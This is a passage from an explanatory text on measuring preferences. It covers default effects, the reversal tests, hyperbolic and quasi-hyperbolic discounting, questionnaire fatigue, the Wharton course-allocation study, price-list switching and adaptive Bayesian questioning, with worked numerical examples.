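The same 1,920 people also imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to register as organ donors. Here the default did matter. When refusal was the default, 62.5 per cent agreed to register, compared with 69.7 per cent with no default and 73.5 per cent when consent was the default. The 11-point gap between the two defaults is much smaller than in the original experiment by Johnson and Goldstein (2003), where 42 per cent agreed when refusal was the default and 82 per cent when consent was.

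*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people. An opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect was significantly positive in 46 comparisons, not significant in ten and significantly negative in two. The 27 points are the difference between opt-out and opt-in, so uptake without any default will usually differ from uptake under either one by less than that.

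Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two coders judge which causes of default effects were likely to be present in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like advice or like the status quo, but not where leaving them took more effort. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the experiments made leaving the default hard. Governments sometimes do make it hard. In Chile, people who did not want to donate organs could once tick a box, but were later required to provide a notarised statement.

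Averages like this are too high if researchers publish mainly their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, though they urge caution because the results varied so much. There is a wider dispute about nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any option. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges, including defaults, and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data and got 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the correction lowered the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. Szászi and colleagues (2022) also put the corrected average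 for all nudges near zero, but they named defaults as an exception.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume a symmetric bell curve of true effects. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired in studies that nobody published. But the published results would look the same if few studies were missing and most nudges did little while a few did a lot, and we can't tell from the data which is the case. Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 from the positive results alone, but that estimate is useful only to a designer who already knows that her default won't backfire. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average over such different interventions is meaningless in either case.

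A designer cannot predict from this evidence how strong the default on her own form will be, though time to think seems to matter. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly and little or no effect when they had more time. People also accept defaults more often late in a long questionnaire.

### The reversal tests

Sometimes the designer knows only that one person refuses a change, and can't show her the same choice with another default. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes two tests for such cases. The paper discusses people who oppose raising human intelligence, but the tests work for any quantity that can go up or down.

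The *reversal test* checks for status-quo bias by asking people who reject a change whether they would accept the opposite one. For example, a householder has five power cuts a year and declines her electricity company's offer of a battery that would prevent three of them for 40 dollars a year. To apply the test, a surveyor would ask her whether she would accept three more cuts a year for 40 dollars off her bill. If she refuses that too, she implies that five is about the right number for her at this price. Bostrom and Ord say that she then has to explain why. The number depends on the state of the local cables, not on any choice she made. If she has no explanation, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

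Refusing both offers is weak evidence of bias when one person does it, but stronger evidence when many do. If she dislikes being above her ideal number of cuts as much as being below it, she will refuse both offers only when that ideal lies between 3.5 and 6.5. If the ideals of households like hers were spread evenly from 0 to 20, then 15 per cent of them would refuse both offers without any bias. If 60 per cent refuse both, most of them have some other reason to stay with what they have.

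The *double reversal test* adds a hypothetical change in circumstances. Suppose a new factory strains the network and would raise the number of cuts from five to eight a year, and she would now pay 40 dollars a year for the battery to keep it at five. Some years later the factory is about to close, and with the battery she will have only two cuts a year. She could cancel the battery, save the 40 dollars and have five cuts again. If she would rather keep it, she prefers two cuts with the fee to five without it, which is the offer she declined at the start. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is then a strong case that she should have accepted it.

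She can reply in several ways, and Bostrom and Ord accept some of them. Changing has costs of its own, such as the electrician's visit, which is over by the end of the story. The battery was a risk at first, but after several years she knows that it works. In other cases, evolution or a careful engineer may already have tuned the current level. A more awkward objection is that she owns the battery by the end. If she is loss averse, cancelling it feels like a loss, so her last answer may be as biased as her first. The test shows that her answers conflict, but deciding which one to believe takes a further argument.

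### Removing the default

The simplest remedy is to leave the box unticked, but some people will then skip the question, and the company still has to treat them one way or the other. If it counts a skipped question as a refusal, then refusal is the default, whether or not the form shows it.

A forced choice closes that gap. In their second experiment, Johnson and colleagues reminded anyone who had selected neither button and showed the question again. They recommend this method for telling interested people from uninterested ones. It takes respondents more time and may drive some away. It also makes people without an opinion produce one. A "don't know" button helps with that but leaves more answers missing. People who would have benefited from following an expert's default lose that advice. The wording also still matters. Without a default, agreement was 88.5 per cent under "Notify me" and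 70.8 per cent under "Do NOT notify me".

The designer can instead assign the default at random and compare the groups. This measures the bias, which neither of the other remedies does, but it leaves each person's own answer as biased as before. Averaging the groups doesn't recover the answer people would give without a default either. In Johnson and colleagues' "Notify me" version, the average over the two defaults is about 75 per cent, well below the 88.5 per cent who agreed when nothing was preselected. Some methods therefore use only the people whose choice would be the same under either default. The designer also needs about 280 people under each default to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on organ donation in the 2023 study. If the setting takes effect at once, some of these people will end up with a setting that doesn't suit them.

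A designer can't randomise what people already have, but she can hide it. In 1980 the brewer Schlitz served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to 100 confirmed Budweiser drinkers on live television, and between 45 and 55 per cent said they preferred Schlitz. Hiding the label can also mislead. Coca-Cola found in blind tests that people preferred a sweeter recipe by a large margin, and replaced the old one. By the time Samuelson and Zeckhauser wrote, the old recipe was back and outselling the new one by three to one. The company needed to know how people would react to losing the drink they had, but the blind test measured only which taste they liked.

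## Asking about the present and the future

A grocery service can ask a customer which foods she wants a week before delivery or at the door. Even if the foods and prices are identical and no option is the default, many people will choose differently at the door because the food is within reach. Economists and psychologists describe the effect of delay with a discount function, which multiplies the value of an outcome by a number that shrinks as the outcome gets further away in time.

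In *exponential discounting*, every further day of delay removes the same share of the value:

V = A·δ^D,

where A is what the outcome would be worth immediately, D the delay in days and δ the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Someone choosing between 50 euros in 5 days and 80 euros in 40 days compares 50·δ^5 with 80·δ^40. Moving both payments 60 days further off multiplies both sides by δ^60, so whichever was worth more still is. A person with a δ above about 0.987 takes the 80 euros at any distance, and a person with a lower δ takes the 50. If everyone discounted like this, it wouldn't matter when anyone asked the question.

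In hyperbolic discounting the usual formula is

V = A/(1 + k·D),

where a higher k means that value falls faster. With k = 0.05 a day, 50 euros in 5 days is worth 50/1.25 = 40 euros now, and 80 euros in 40 days is worth 80/3 = 26.7, so this person takes the 50. If both payments are 60 days further off, they are worth 50/4.25 = 11.8 and 80/6 = 13.3, and she takes the 80. The larger payment comes 35 days after the smaller one in both cases. But close to the present those 35 days divide its value by 2.4, and further off they divide it by only 1.4. If the dates are fixed and time simply passes, she prefers the 80 euros until the smaller payment is about 38 days away, and the 50 euros from then on.

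*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968, keeps the constant factor δ and adds a single markdown β on everything that is not immediate:

V = A if D = 0, and V = β·δ^D·A if D > 0.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. On the day the 50 euros are due, the person compares 50 with 0.6·80 = 48 and takes the 50. On any earlier day she compares 0.6·50 = 30 with 48 and prefers to wait. In this model she gives the same answer one day ahead as two months ahead, and changes it only on the day the 50 euros are due. With the hyperbolic formula, her answer may already have changed a month ahead. A designer who wants an advance answer therefore needs to know which model is closer to the truth. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, a guide to measuring patience, notes that psychologists mostly use the hyperbola and economists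 β and δ, and that surprisingly few studies allow a comparison.

### Choosing ahead and choosing on the spot

Preferences can reverse even when both options arrive at the same time, if their benefits are spread differently over time. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, give an example that fits a choice between fruit and crisps. Suppose fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, crisps are worth 100 when eaten and 100 later, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. At the moment of eating, fruit is worth 25 + 0.5·200 = 125 and crisps are worth 100 + 0.5·100 = 150. A week ahead, β applies to both the immediate and later benefits, so fruit is worth 112.5 and crisps are worth 100.

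To see whether people behave like this, Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack for the following week from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. A week later the researchers told everyone they could have whatever they liked, without mentioning the earlier choice. Of the 99 people who had chosen fruit in advance, about 70 now took an unhealthy snack. Of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack, about five switched to fruit. Response noise alone would have moved roughly as many people one way as the other. Many employees felt they ought to take what they had ordered, so the experiment may understate how much their wishes had changed.

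The researchers also varied how hungry people were by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Hunger affected even the choices made a week ahead. Among people choosing a snack for an after-lunch visit, 13 of the 50 asked after lunch picked an unhealthy one, compared with 22 of the 50 asked late in the afternoon. So answers given in advance still depend partly on how people feel when asked. But hunger can't explain most of the switching, because switching was just as common among people who were in the same state both times. In the group visited after lunch on both occasions, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 per cent in advance to about 70 per cent on the spot.

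People's weekly food shopping shows a shift similar to the one with free snacks. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a home delivery scheme with 389 customers of two grocery stores in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers did not know they were in an experiment. Each had a budget and ordered from a list of 20 foods a week before delivery. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges, and 46 per cent of customers exchanged at least one item. They could have ordered any of the resulting baskets in the first place.

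A single exchange proves little, since the customer may have bought spinach in the meantime. Overall, though, the exchanges left the baskets with fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Sadoff and colleagues also ruled out chance as the explanation by fitting a model with random variation in people's choices.

In later weeks, customers could choose before the delivery to give up the right to make exchanges. Of those who had made an exchange in the first week, 44 per cent gave it up, compared with 60 per cent of those who had not. So a designer can't find the people whose answers will change by asking who wants to be held to their first answers. People who make exchanges may be unaware of the problem, as Sadoff and colleagues suggest, or they may like having the choice. People who never make exchanges also lose nothing by giving up the right.

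Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, found a related pattern in four months of records from an online DVD rental service. They compared films people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, with films they want to watch, such as action films. The same customer kept the "should" films significantly longer. Customers were also more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the "should" film first. The length of a rental is weak evidence, because a renter may keep a documentary while waiting for a free evening. The reversed order is stronger evidence, because the customer must have had both films at home and finished with the later one first. A service that planned its stock from rental requests would overestimate how soon people want to watch documentaries, while one that recommended only what people watched first would rarely suggest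 them.

### Money and effort

Most older measurements of patience use money, which is a poor substitute for snacks and films because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it. Someone who wants a good dinner tonight can usually pay for it from savings, whether an experimenter pays her this evening or next month. Her choice between the two payments may therefore depend more on her bank balance than on temptation. She can't use savings in the same way to change when she receives a snack or does an hour of dull work.

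Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, compared choices about money and work. They had people allocate real tasks over time, checked later whether they would change the allocation, and ran a companion study with payments. Participants showed very little inconsistency in their choices about money and considerably more present bias in their choices about work. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment and a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer as evidence that present bias is robust for effort but often small or statistically insignificant for money.

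In one study, *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon (2013) asked 65 students in Rotterdam about hypothetical sums of money. When they fitted the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β was 0.92, a markdown of about 8 per cent on anything not immediate. That is too close to 1 to produce many reversals. The estimate doesn't show that these students would stick to a plan to exercise or eat fruit, since the choice tasks in *Measuring time and risk preferences* predicted decisions outside finance poorly.

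Even the estimates of present bias for effort may be too low. To keep costs down, experimenters usually carry out only one of each participant's choices, picked at random, so someone who decides to put off today's work knows the decision probably won't count. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the workday and once when work was imminent. He found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. His paper is a recent draft, but its finding fits most decisions outside the laboratory, where people get what they choose.

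In the work experiment, people who showed more present bias were more likely to want a commitment, unlike in the grocery deliveries. But according to Sadoff and colleagues, inconsistency explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in who wanted one. Neither result supports using a question about commitment to decide whose answers need checking.

### When a person will switch

If a discount function describes someone well, we should be able to estimate her k from a few questions and calculate when her preference will flip. Glautier and colleagues (2022) tested this in a preregistered study, *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*. They asked people online to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and either 820 or 1,000 pounds later. They used the answers to calculate each person's discount rates and design two questions for that person. If the function described the person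 well, she would choose the 1,000 pounds when both sums were in the future, but switch to the 820 pounds when they were available immediately.

Very few of the 107 people in the final analysis switched. Most took the smaller, earlier sum both times. The formulas correctly identified delays at which people would wait both times, so a switch presumably occurs at some delay between the ones tested, earlier than the formulas predicted. Glautier and colleagues suggest that the predictions were off because the questions used for estimation had delays averaging 4.3 months, while those in the test averaged 54.4 months. This makes it a hard test, but a designer who asks about next month and applies the answer to a pension is also extrapolating from short delays to long ones.

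The sample was also unusually favourable to the formulas. Glautier and colleagues removed 89 of 282 people because the value they placed on the money did not fall steadily as the delay grew, and 84 more because they did not discount the smaller sum more steeply than the larger one. The second condition matters because exponential discounting can also produce reversals if small sums lose value faster than large ones, so a reversal does not prove hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic formula predicted the test answers better for 75 of the 107 people, but an exponential formula fitted all the answers combined better.

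Some people discount the far future more steeply than the near future, which is the opposite of hyperbolic discounting. In a second experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues gave 50 students in Paris a one in twenty chance each of receiving one of their choices for real, and 26 per cent showed this pattern. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting would adjust such people's answers in the wrong direction. Some of the curvature in people's answers may also come from the difficulty of comparing distant sums rather than from their attitude to time.

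### What else looks like impatience

A person may prefer money today because she doubts that she will get a later payment. A woman who doesn't discount the future at all but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a promised payment won't arrive would want at least about 111 euros next month instead of 100 euros today. If both payments are in the future and she trusts them equally, she will wait for even one euro more. Someone with β = 0.9 would give the same answers. Cheung warns that experiments overstate present bias when the immediate payment is more credible or easier to collect. The woman's doubts may be reasonable and relevant to this offer, but they don't show that she would be impatient about anything else.

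People also discount future losses less than future gains. The median student in Rotterdam considered gaining 500 euros in five years as good as gaining 296.50 euros now (59 per cent of the amount), and losing 500 euros in five years as bad as losing 390.50 euros now (78 per cent). These answers were all hypothetical, since few people volunteer for a study in which they might lose hundreds of euros. If an energy company asks customers about a future rebate and applies the resulting discount rate to a future bill, it will underestimate how much the bill bothers them.

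A third source of error is the assumption that twice as much money is twice as good. Someone who is indifferent between 100 euros today and 120 euros in a year seems to discount at 20 per cent a year. But if her satisfaction grows with the square root of the amount, 120 euros gives her only √1.2 ≈ 1.095 times as much satisfaction as 100, and her discount rate is about 9.5 per cent.

How to correct for this is less clear. Some economists estimate the curvature from a person's choices between gambles, which lowers the estimated discount rates substantially. Others estimate it from choices over time, where the value of money turns out to be nearly proportional to the amount and the correction changes little. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured both in the same people. For gains, the value of money was curved in choices about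 risk but straight in choices about time, and a person's curvature in one did not predict their curvature in the other. Using the curvature from gambles to correct discount rates would therefore overcorrect on average and shift individuals' rates for no good reason. The same experiments found no correlation between people's loss aversion in choices about risk and in choices about time.

The layout of a price list also affects how patient people seem. Li and Zhong (2022), in *Reference Dependence in Intertemporal Preference*, used price lists with 20 rows. In one list, the fixed option was 45 dollars today, and the alternative was 5 dollars today plus an amount in six months that rose from 40 to 59 dollars. In other lists, the fixed option was a payment in six months. The average six-month discount factor was 0.85 when the fixed option paid out today and 0.95 when it paid out later. These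 correspond to annual interest rates of about 38 and 11 per cent.

Li and Zhong explain this the way Sprenger explained his results with gambles, by proposing that people take the fixed option as their reference point. The explanation also fits a 1988 finding by the economist George Loewenstein that people wanted more money to wait a year for a video recorder than they would pay to get it now instead of in a year. Their answers reflected both impatience and the gap between buying and selling prices that the Danish drivers showed.

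### Dates, delays and asking twice

A question about the future should give the date of each outcome. "In a week" means a different day if the question is asked on Monday than if it is asked on Thursday, so someone who answers it on both days is answering two different questions. With a fixed date, such as Friday 20 November, a designer can ask about the same day in October and again when it arrives. Dates also make it clear that both payments in a choice are scheduled, although a distrustful person may still doubt that they will be made.

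To separate general impatience from present bias, the designer can add a front-end delay, which means putting even the earlier option some way into the future. Suppose a woman would accept 125 euros in a month instead of 100 today, and 110 euros in two months instead of 100 in one month. With δ now the factor for a month, the quasi-hyperbolic formula gives

100 = β·δ·125 and β·δ·100 = β·δ²·110.

In the second equation β cancels, so δ = 100/110 = 0.91. Putting this into the first gives β = 110/125 = 0.88. A respondent asked only about today would seem to discount at 25 per cent a month, although her rate between two future dates is 10 per cent. The estimate of β still includes any distrust that applies only to later payments. Sending today's payment by the same route as the later one reduces this effect.

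Whether to use a front-end delay depends on the decision being studied. A delay suits a pension fund that wants to know how its members compare income at 70 with income at 80, because both outcomes are distant and an immediate option would only add noise. It does not suit a meal service that wants to know what people will eat when the box arrives, because it leaves out the temptation that will affect them most.

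The calculation for the woman above also assumes that in a month she will choose between an immediate payment and a later one as she does today. The only direct way to find out is to ask her again then. Cheung recommends doing this only where present bias is a main concern, because it takes more organisation and some people drop out. But it can be manageable. Read and van Leeuwen signed up 240 people and found all but 14 of them a week later. Their routine is worth copying. They didn't remind people of their earlier choices, and when anyone asked, they showed a list with names but no choices. They also compared people who were equally hungry both times, and a designer can do much the same by asking both questions at the same time of day.

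A service can ask a random sample of its users about both the present and the future. It should keep both answers and the time of each, because the difference alone doesn't show which answer should count. It should ask about the thing itself, such as meals or hours of work, rather than money, and ask separately about later costs and later benefits. If it uses price lists, it should hold the earlier option fixed in half of them and the later option fixed in the other half.

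When even a second question is too much to ask, a survey item can give a rough warning of present bias. Cheung describes a German household survey that asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I live for today and do not think about tomorrow". The answers predicted people's choices in a paid experiment when the earlier payment was immediate, but not when both payments were in the future.

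## How long and difficult questionnaires produce inconsistent answers

The remedies for framing, defaults and timing all require extra questions, because respondents must answer again with a second frame, a second default or on a second date. Many questionnaires are already long. Comparing every pair among n options takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, so a meal service needs 45 questions to compare 10 dishes and 300 to compare 25. At ten seconds a question, comparing 25 dishes takes 50 minutes, and asking again on a second date doubles that.

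The service can ask far fewer questions if it assumes that the customer's choices contain no circular triads. It builds a ranked list and places each new dish by comparing it with the dish in the middle, then with the middle of whichever half it falls into, repeating this until the dish has a place. For 25 dishes this takes at most 94 questions. But one careless answer can leave a dish in the wrong half of the list, and the service won't detect it, because it skips every question whose answer it could work out from the others, including some that would have exposed the mistake. Adaptive questionnaires reduce the number of questions further.

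Asking for a value from 0 to 100 takes only 25 questions, but the customer has to use the scale consistently. If she gives 70 to a curry at the start and 60 to a stew she likes just as much twenty dishes later, the service will conclude that she prefers the curry. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, had people rate the same films on three occasions. On a five-star scale, a person's ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which two occasions they compared.

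### How people cope with too many questions

The simplest effect of a long questionnaire is fatigue. Tired people put less effort into each answer, so their answers become less consistent, though the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Not Bored Yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) examined a range of surveys that asked each person to make a series of hypothetical choices, and found no clear decline in consistency from the earlier choices to the later ones. But such surveys seldom run to hundreds of questions, so the result doesn't show that people could make 300 comparisons just as consistently.

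The difficulty of each question may matter as much as the number of questions. *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) found that people chose less consistently when each question gave them more information to compare. A driver can easily compare two trips that differ only in time and cost. If the trips also differ in reliability, comfort, parking and emissions, she has six differences to weigh and may simplify the task.

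Respondents can simplify the task by attending to a single attribute. A driver who always picks the cheaper trip will answer quickly and perfectly consistently. The analyst will conclude that the driver values an hour of her time at less than the lowest rate in the survey. That may be true, but she would have given the same answers if she had never looked at the travel times. Including a question in which paying one krone more saves half an hour helps distinguish the two cases. If she still picks the cheaper trip, she is probably ignoring time.

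People can also respond to difficult questions by choosing the default or the status quo. Boxall, Adamowicz and Moon (2009), in *Complexity in Choice Experiments*, found that people chose the status quo more often as the choices became more complex. An analyst who treats those answers as true preferences will underestimate how much people want a change.

Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) found a related pattern among people configuring cars and tailored suits. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, they varied the order in which customers chose the features. Customers who began with the features that had the most options accepted the default more often later. For the cars, the order changed the average price by about 1,500 euros. Only the order differed between the groups, so taste can't explain the gap. A car maker that always asks about the engine last might wrongly conclude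 that its customers don't care much about engines.

On a rating scale, tired respondents give ratings closer to the middle. Suppose a customer would rate one dish 90 and another 30 if she thought about them, but she is tired and moves both ratings halfway towards 50, entering 70 and 40. The order is still right, but the gap has halved, and if the service averages her ratings with other people's, hers will count for less than they should.

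Learning works in the opposite direction to fatigue. The first few answers in a questionnaire can be the worst, because people are still working out what the question means and what they think. Someone rating films who gives the first good one five stars can't rate a better one higher. By the tenth film, she knows roughly what range to expect. Learning may also be why Hess, Hensher and Daly found no clear decline, since it can hide fatigue when early and late answers are compared. A few practice questions at the start let people learn without affecting the results.

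### Choosing courses at Wharton

Students at the Wharton business school used to bid points for places in popular courses in an auction. The school was considering a system in which students would report their preferences and a computer would do the buying. It would give every student an almost equal budget of points, find prices at which the courses roughly filled up, and buy each student the best schedule within their budget. This works well only if students accurately report which schedules they prefer. Budish and Kessler (2016) tested whether they could in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*.

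In one experiment, 132 MBA students sat in a computer room with a list of 25 real courses for the coming term. Five courses make a schedule, so there were roughly 50,000 possible schedules, far too many to rank. The students gave each course they wanted a value from 1 to 100. They could also add or subtract points for a pair of courses, for example if they wanted either of two accounting courses but not both. The computer scored a schedule by adding up these numbers. Students had ten minutes, and could at any time see the ten schedules with the highest current scores.

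Each student also used the auction, and half of the sessions started with it. Afterwards, students chose directly between up to 19 pairs of complete schedules. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, reasoning that comparing two schedules is much easier than assigning numbers to 25 courses.

The values students gave to courses contradicted their direct choices between schedules in 15.6 per cent of 1,661 comparisons, and about three quarters of the students contradicted themselves at least once. Most contradictions were small. The median gap between the two schedules' scores was 38 points, about a third of the value of one favourite course, and contradictions with gaps above 100 points occurred in only 2.4 per cent of all comparisons. When students said they strongly preferred one of the schedules, the contradiction rate fell to 7.9 per cent.

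Some of these contradictions probably came from errors in the direct choices rather than in the values. Each student's first and last choices were between the same two schedules, one from the auction and one from the new system, with left and right swapped. Of the 115 students for whom these schedules differed, 17 changed their answer. If errors are independent, this implies an error in about 8 per cent of direct choices, which would account for roughly half of the contradictions. The true share is probably smaller, because a student's own two schedules were often similar and so hard to choose between. The students also knew they would not be enrolled in the schedules they picked, so they may have taken less care than in a real allocation.

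The mistakes harmed students because the new system chose schedules using the values they had entered, which in many cases did not reflect what they wanted. In the repeated comparison, 56 students picked the new system's schedule both times and 42 picked the auction's both times. The entered values implied that 79 would prefer the new system's schedule and 35 the auction's. Random slips in the direct choices explain little of this difference, because the 56 and the 42 had all given the same answer twice. Envy showed a similar difference. By their direct choices, 40 students envied fewer of their classmates' schedules under the new system and 23 envied fewer under the auction, whereas the entered values implied 35 and 4.

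### Why values were harder than rankings

Budish and Kessler then separated comparisons that depended only on how a student ranked the courses from those that depended on the exact values she entered. Suppose one schedule contains a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th choices and another contains her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. The first schedule is better whatever values she entered, because she ranked each of its courses above the corresponding course in the other. But if one schedule contains her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th choices and the other her 3rd to 7th, which is better depends on how much more she values her top two choices than the rest.

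For example, she may give her ten best courses 100, 80, 60, 55, 50, 48, 45, 40, 35 and 30 points. The schedule with her two favourites then scores 285 and the one with her middle choices scores 258. If she had given her favourites 90 and 62 instead, her ranking would be the same. But the scores would be 257 and 258, and the computer would choose the schedule with her middle choices. Few people could say with confidence whether their second choice is worth 80 points or 62.

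Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the comparison depended on exact values, a large difference given an average rate of about 16 per cent. This was partly because these comparisons were often closer. When Budish and Kessler allowed for the gap between the two scores, the difference fell to 15 points, so reporting values seems to be difficult in itself. A designer who needs only a ranking should therefore ask only for a ranking, though that would not have been enough at Wharton.

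Adding points for pairs of courses caused no detectable extra mistakes, but the median student never used the option. A student who wanted at most one of six marketing courses would have had to enter 15 adjustments, one for each pair. Students couldn't enter some wishes at all, such as having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday or having no long gaps between classes. Contradictions were about 6 percentage points more likely when the schedule with the lower score had one of these features and the other didn't. This estimate is only marginally significant, but it suggests a problem that students can't solve by answering more carefully. Allowing more kinds of answer would capture more of what people care about, but it would also make the form harder to use.

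Wharton's committee decided that more ways of entering preferences would make the form too complicated, so the school kept the same form when it adopted the new system in 2013. It trained students in how to set values and let them see many more than ten of their top schedules. The share of students satisfied with their schedule rose from 45 per cent in the auction's last year to 64 per cent in the new system's first year. The auction had other faults, so better reporting can't explain the whole increase, but the reports were evidently good enough to be useful.

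### Switching back and forth in a price list

A price list makes some inconsistent answers easy to see. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, gave students in Vietnam two lists of coin tosses to accept or refuse. In the first, heads always won 10,000 dong (about 40 US cents), while the loss on tails rose from nothing to 10,000 dong over 11 rows. The second doubled the prize and had 21 rows. A consistent student would switch from accepting to refusing at most once as the loss grew, but 27.5 per cent switched more than once in the first list and 28.8 per cent in the second.

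Someone who refuses a possible loss of 4,000 dong and then accepts one of 5,000 for the same prize can't be following any fixed λ. She may find several rows about equally attractive, or she may have stopped reading. Fatigue may have contributed, since the students had already played some 20 rounds of a market game. List length doesn't seem to have mattered much. The second list was almost twice as long as the first, but nearly the same share of students switched more than once.

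Researchers often drop people who switch more than once, because the method needs a single switching row. The results can depend on whom they drop. Shapiro and Vu found a median λ of 2.58 among the 44 students who had one normal switching point in both lists. When they added 12 students who had a normal switching point in only one list, the median fell to 2.25. These groups are small, so chance may explain part of the difference. Requiring a switching point can also remove people whose answers make sense. Because the loss never exceeds the prize in these lists, a loss-tolerant student would accept every toss and never switch.

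In a much larger survey, reported in *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences*, Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022) gave people in eight European countries 35 choices in four price lists. They used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and region. In all, 16.5 per cent of respondents switched more than once, and excluding them from one analysis reduced the sample from 12,669 to 10,571.

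The people who remained were probably not typical of the population. In Meissner and colleagues' main model, random answers were more common among people with less education, lower incomes or children, and among those who did badly on a short reasoning test. Dropping inconsistent people probably leaves a sample that is more educated and better off. It may also raise the average λ, because people who did well on the test were more loss averse. Chapman and colleagues also found greater loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability.

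Removing the multiple switchers also changed some conclusions about risk. In the full sample, people who had children, lived with a partner or lived in a city chose the safer gamble significantly less often than others. None of these differences was significant in the reduced sample. Each correct answer on the reasoning test was associated with 0.22 more safe choices out of 14 in the full sample, but only 0.10 more in the reduced one.

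Even that remaining link may be an effect of careless answering. In the 14-row list, a person who answers at random makes 7 safe choices on average, while a fairly cautious person who pays attention might make 10. If the cautious person answers half of the rows at random, she will make about 8.5 and look less cautious than she is. When people with low test scores answer carelessly more often, people with high scores will therefore appear more cautious by comparison. In the main model, which allows for random answers, people with high scores were instead less risk averse. Dropping multiple switchers didn't reveal this, because someone who picks a single switching row without thinking stays in the sample. Software that allows only one switch has the same weakness, since it makes careless people look consistent.

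### How many questions to ask

A short questionnaire leaves the designer unsure of the answer, and a long one may add answers that are worse than the ones she already has. Whether the extra answers are still worth having depends on how they are worse. Suppose the travel assistant asks a driver ten questions about the value of her time, and each answer scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 6 kroner. The average of the ten has a typical error of 6/√10, or 1.9 kroner. The assistant then asks ten more, and because she is tired, these scatter by 8 kroner. The typical error of all twenty is

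√(10·6² + 10·8²)/20 ≈ 1.6 kroner,

so the tired answers still help. In general, one more unbiased answer makes a plain average worse only if its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is more than about twice the average variance of the answers so far.

Now suppose that when she is tired she also favours the cheaper trip, which lowers each of the last ten answers by 6 kroner. The average of all twenty is then 3 kroner too low, and the typical error rises to √(3² + 1.6²), or 3.4 kroner. The assistant would have got a more accurate estimate by stopping after ten. The tendency of tired respondents to fall back on the default or a single attribute is therefore a stronger reason to keep a questionnaire short than their loss of concentration is.

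The designer rarely knows in advance when people will start to simplify, but she can ask the questions in a different random order for each person. The late answers will then cover the same mix of questions as the early ones, so if people choose the default or the cheapest option more often towards the end, she can see roughly where to stop. Randomising also prevents the problem Levav and colleagues found with the cars, where coming late always affected the same features. Randomising doesn't improve the late answers, so an especially important question should come soon after the practice questions for everyone.

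## Choosing each question from the earlier answers

A driver who has just refused to pay 5 kroner to save ten minutes will almost certainly refuse to pay 8. An adaptive questionnaire skips that second question and asks one whose answer is harder to predict. It needs a model of what the answers depend on, such as the value function with λ, and a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible λ before the person has answered anything. The software calculates how much each question on a list can be expected to change those probabilities, and asks the one with the largest expected change. After each answer, it updates the probabilities and chooses the next question in the same way, until a stopping rule ends the questionnaire.

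### Updating after an answer

Suppose a person's λ is either 1 or 2, with equal odds, and the software offers her an even chance of winning 15 euros or losing 10. If satisfaction is otherwise proportional to money, the gamble is worth ½·15 − ½·λ·10, which is 2.5 when λ is 1 and −2.5 when λ is 2. She should therefore accept if her λ is 1 and refuse if it is 2, but one answer in ten is a mistake. If she accepts, the probability that her λ is 1 rises to

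0.5·0.9 / (0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.1) = 0.9.

If the software later repeats the gamble and she refuses it, the probability falls to

0.9·0.1 / (0.9·0.1 + 0.1·0.9) = 0.5,

which is where it started. If she had accepted both times, it would have been 98.8 per cent.

One mistake in ten is a realistic rate. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people give the same answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time when a risky choice is repeated. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on both occasions, people get 8 to 15 per cent of answers wrong.

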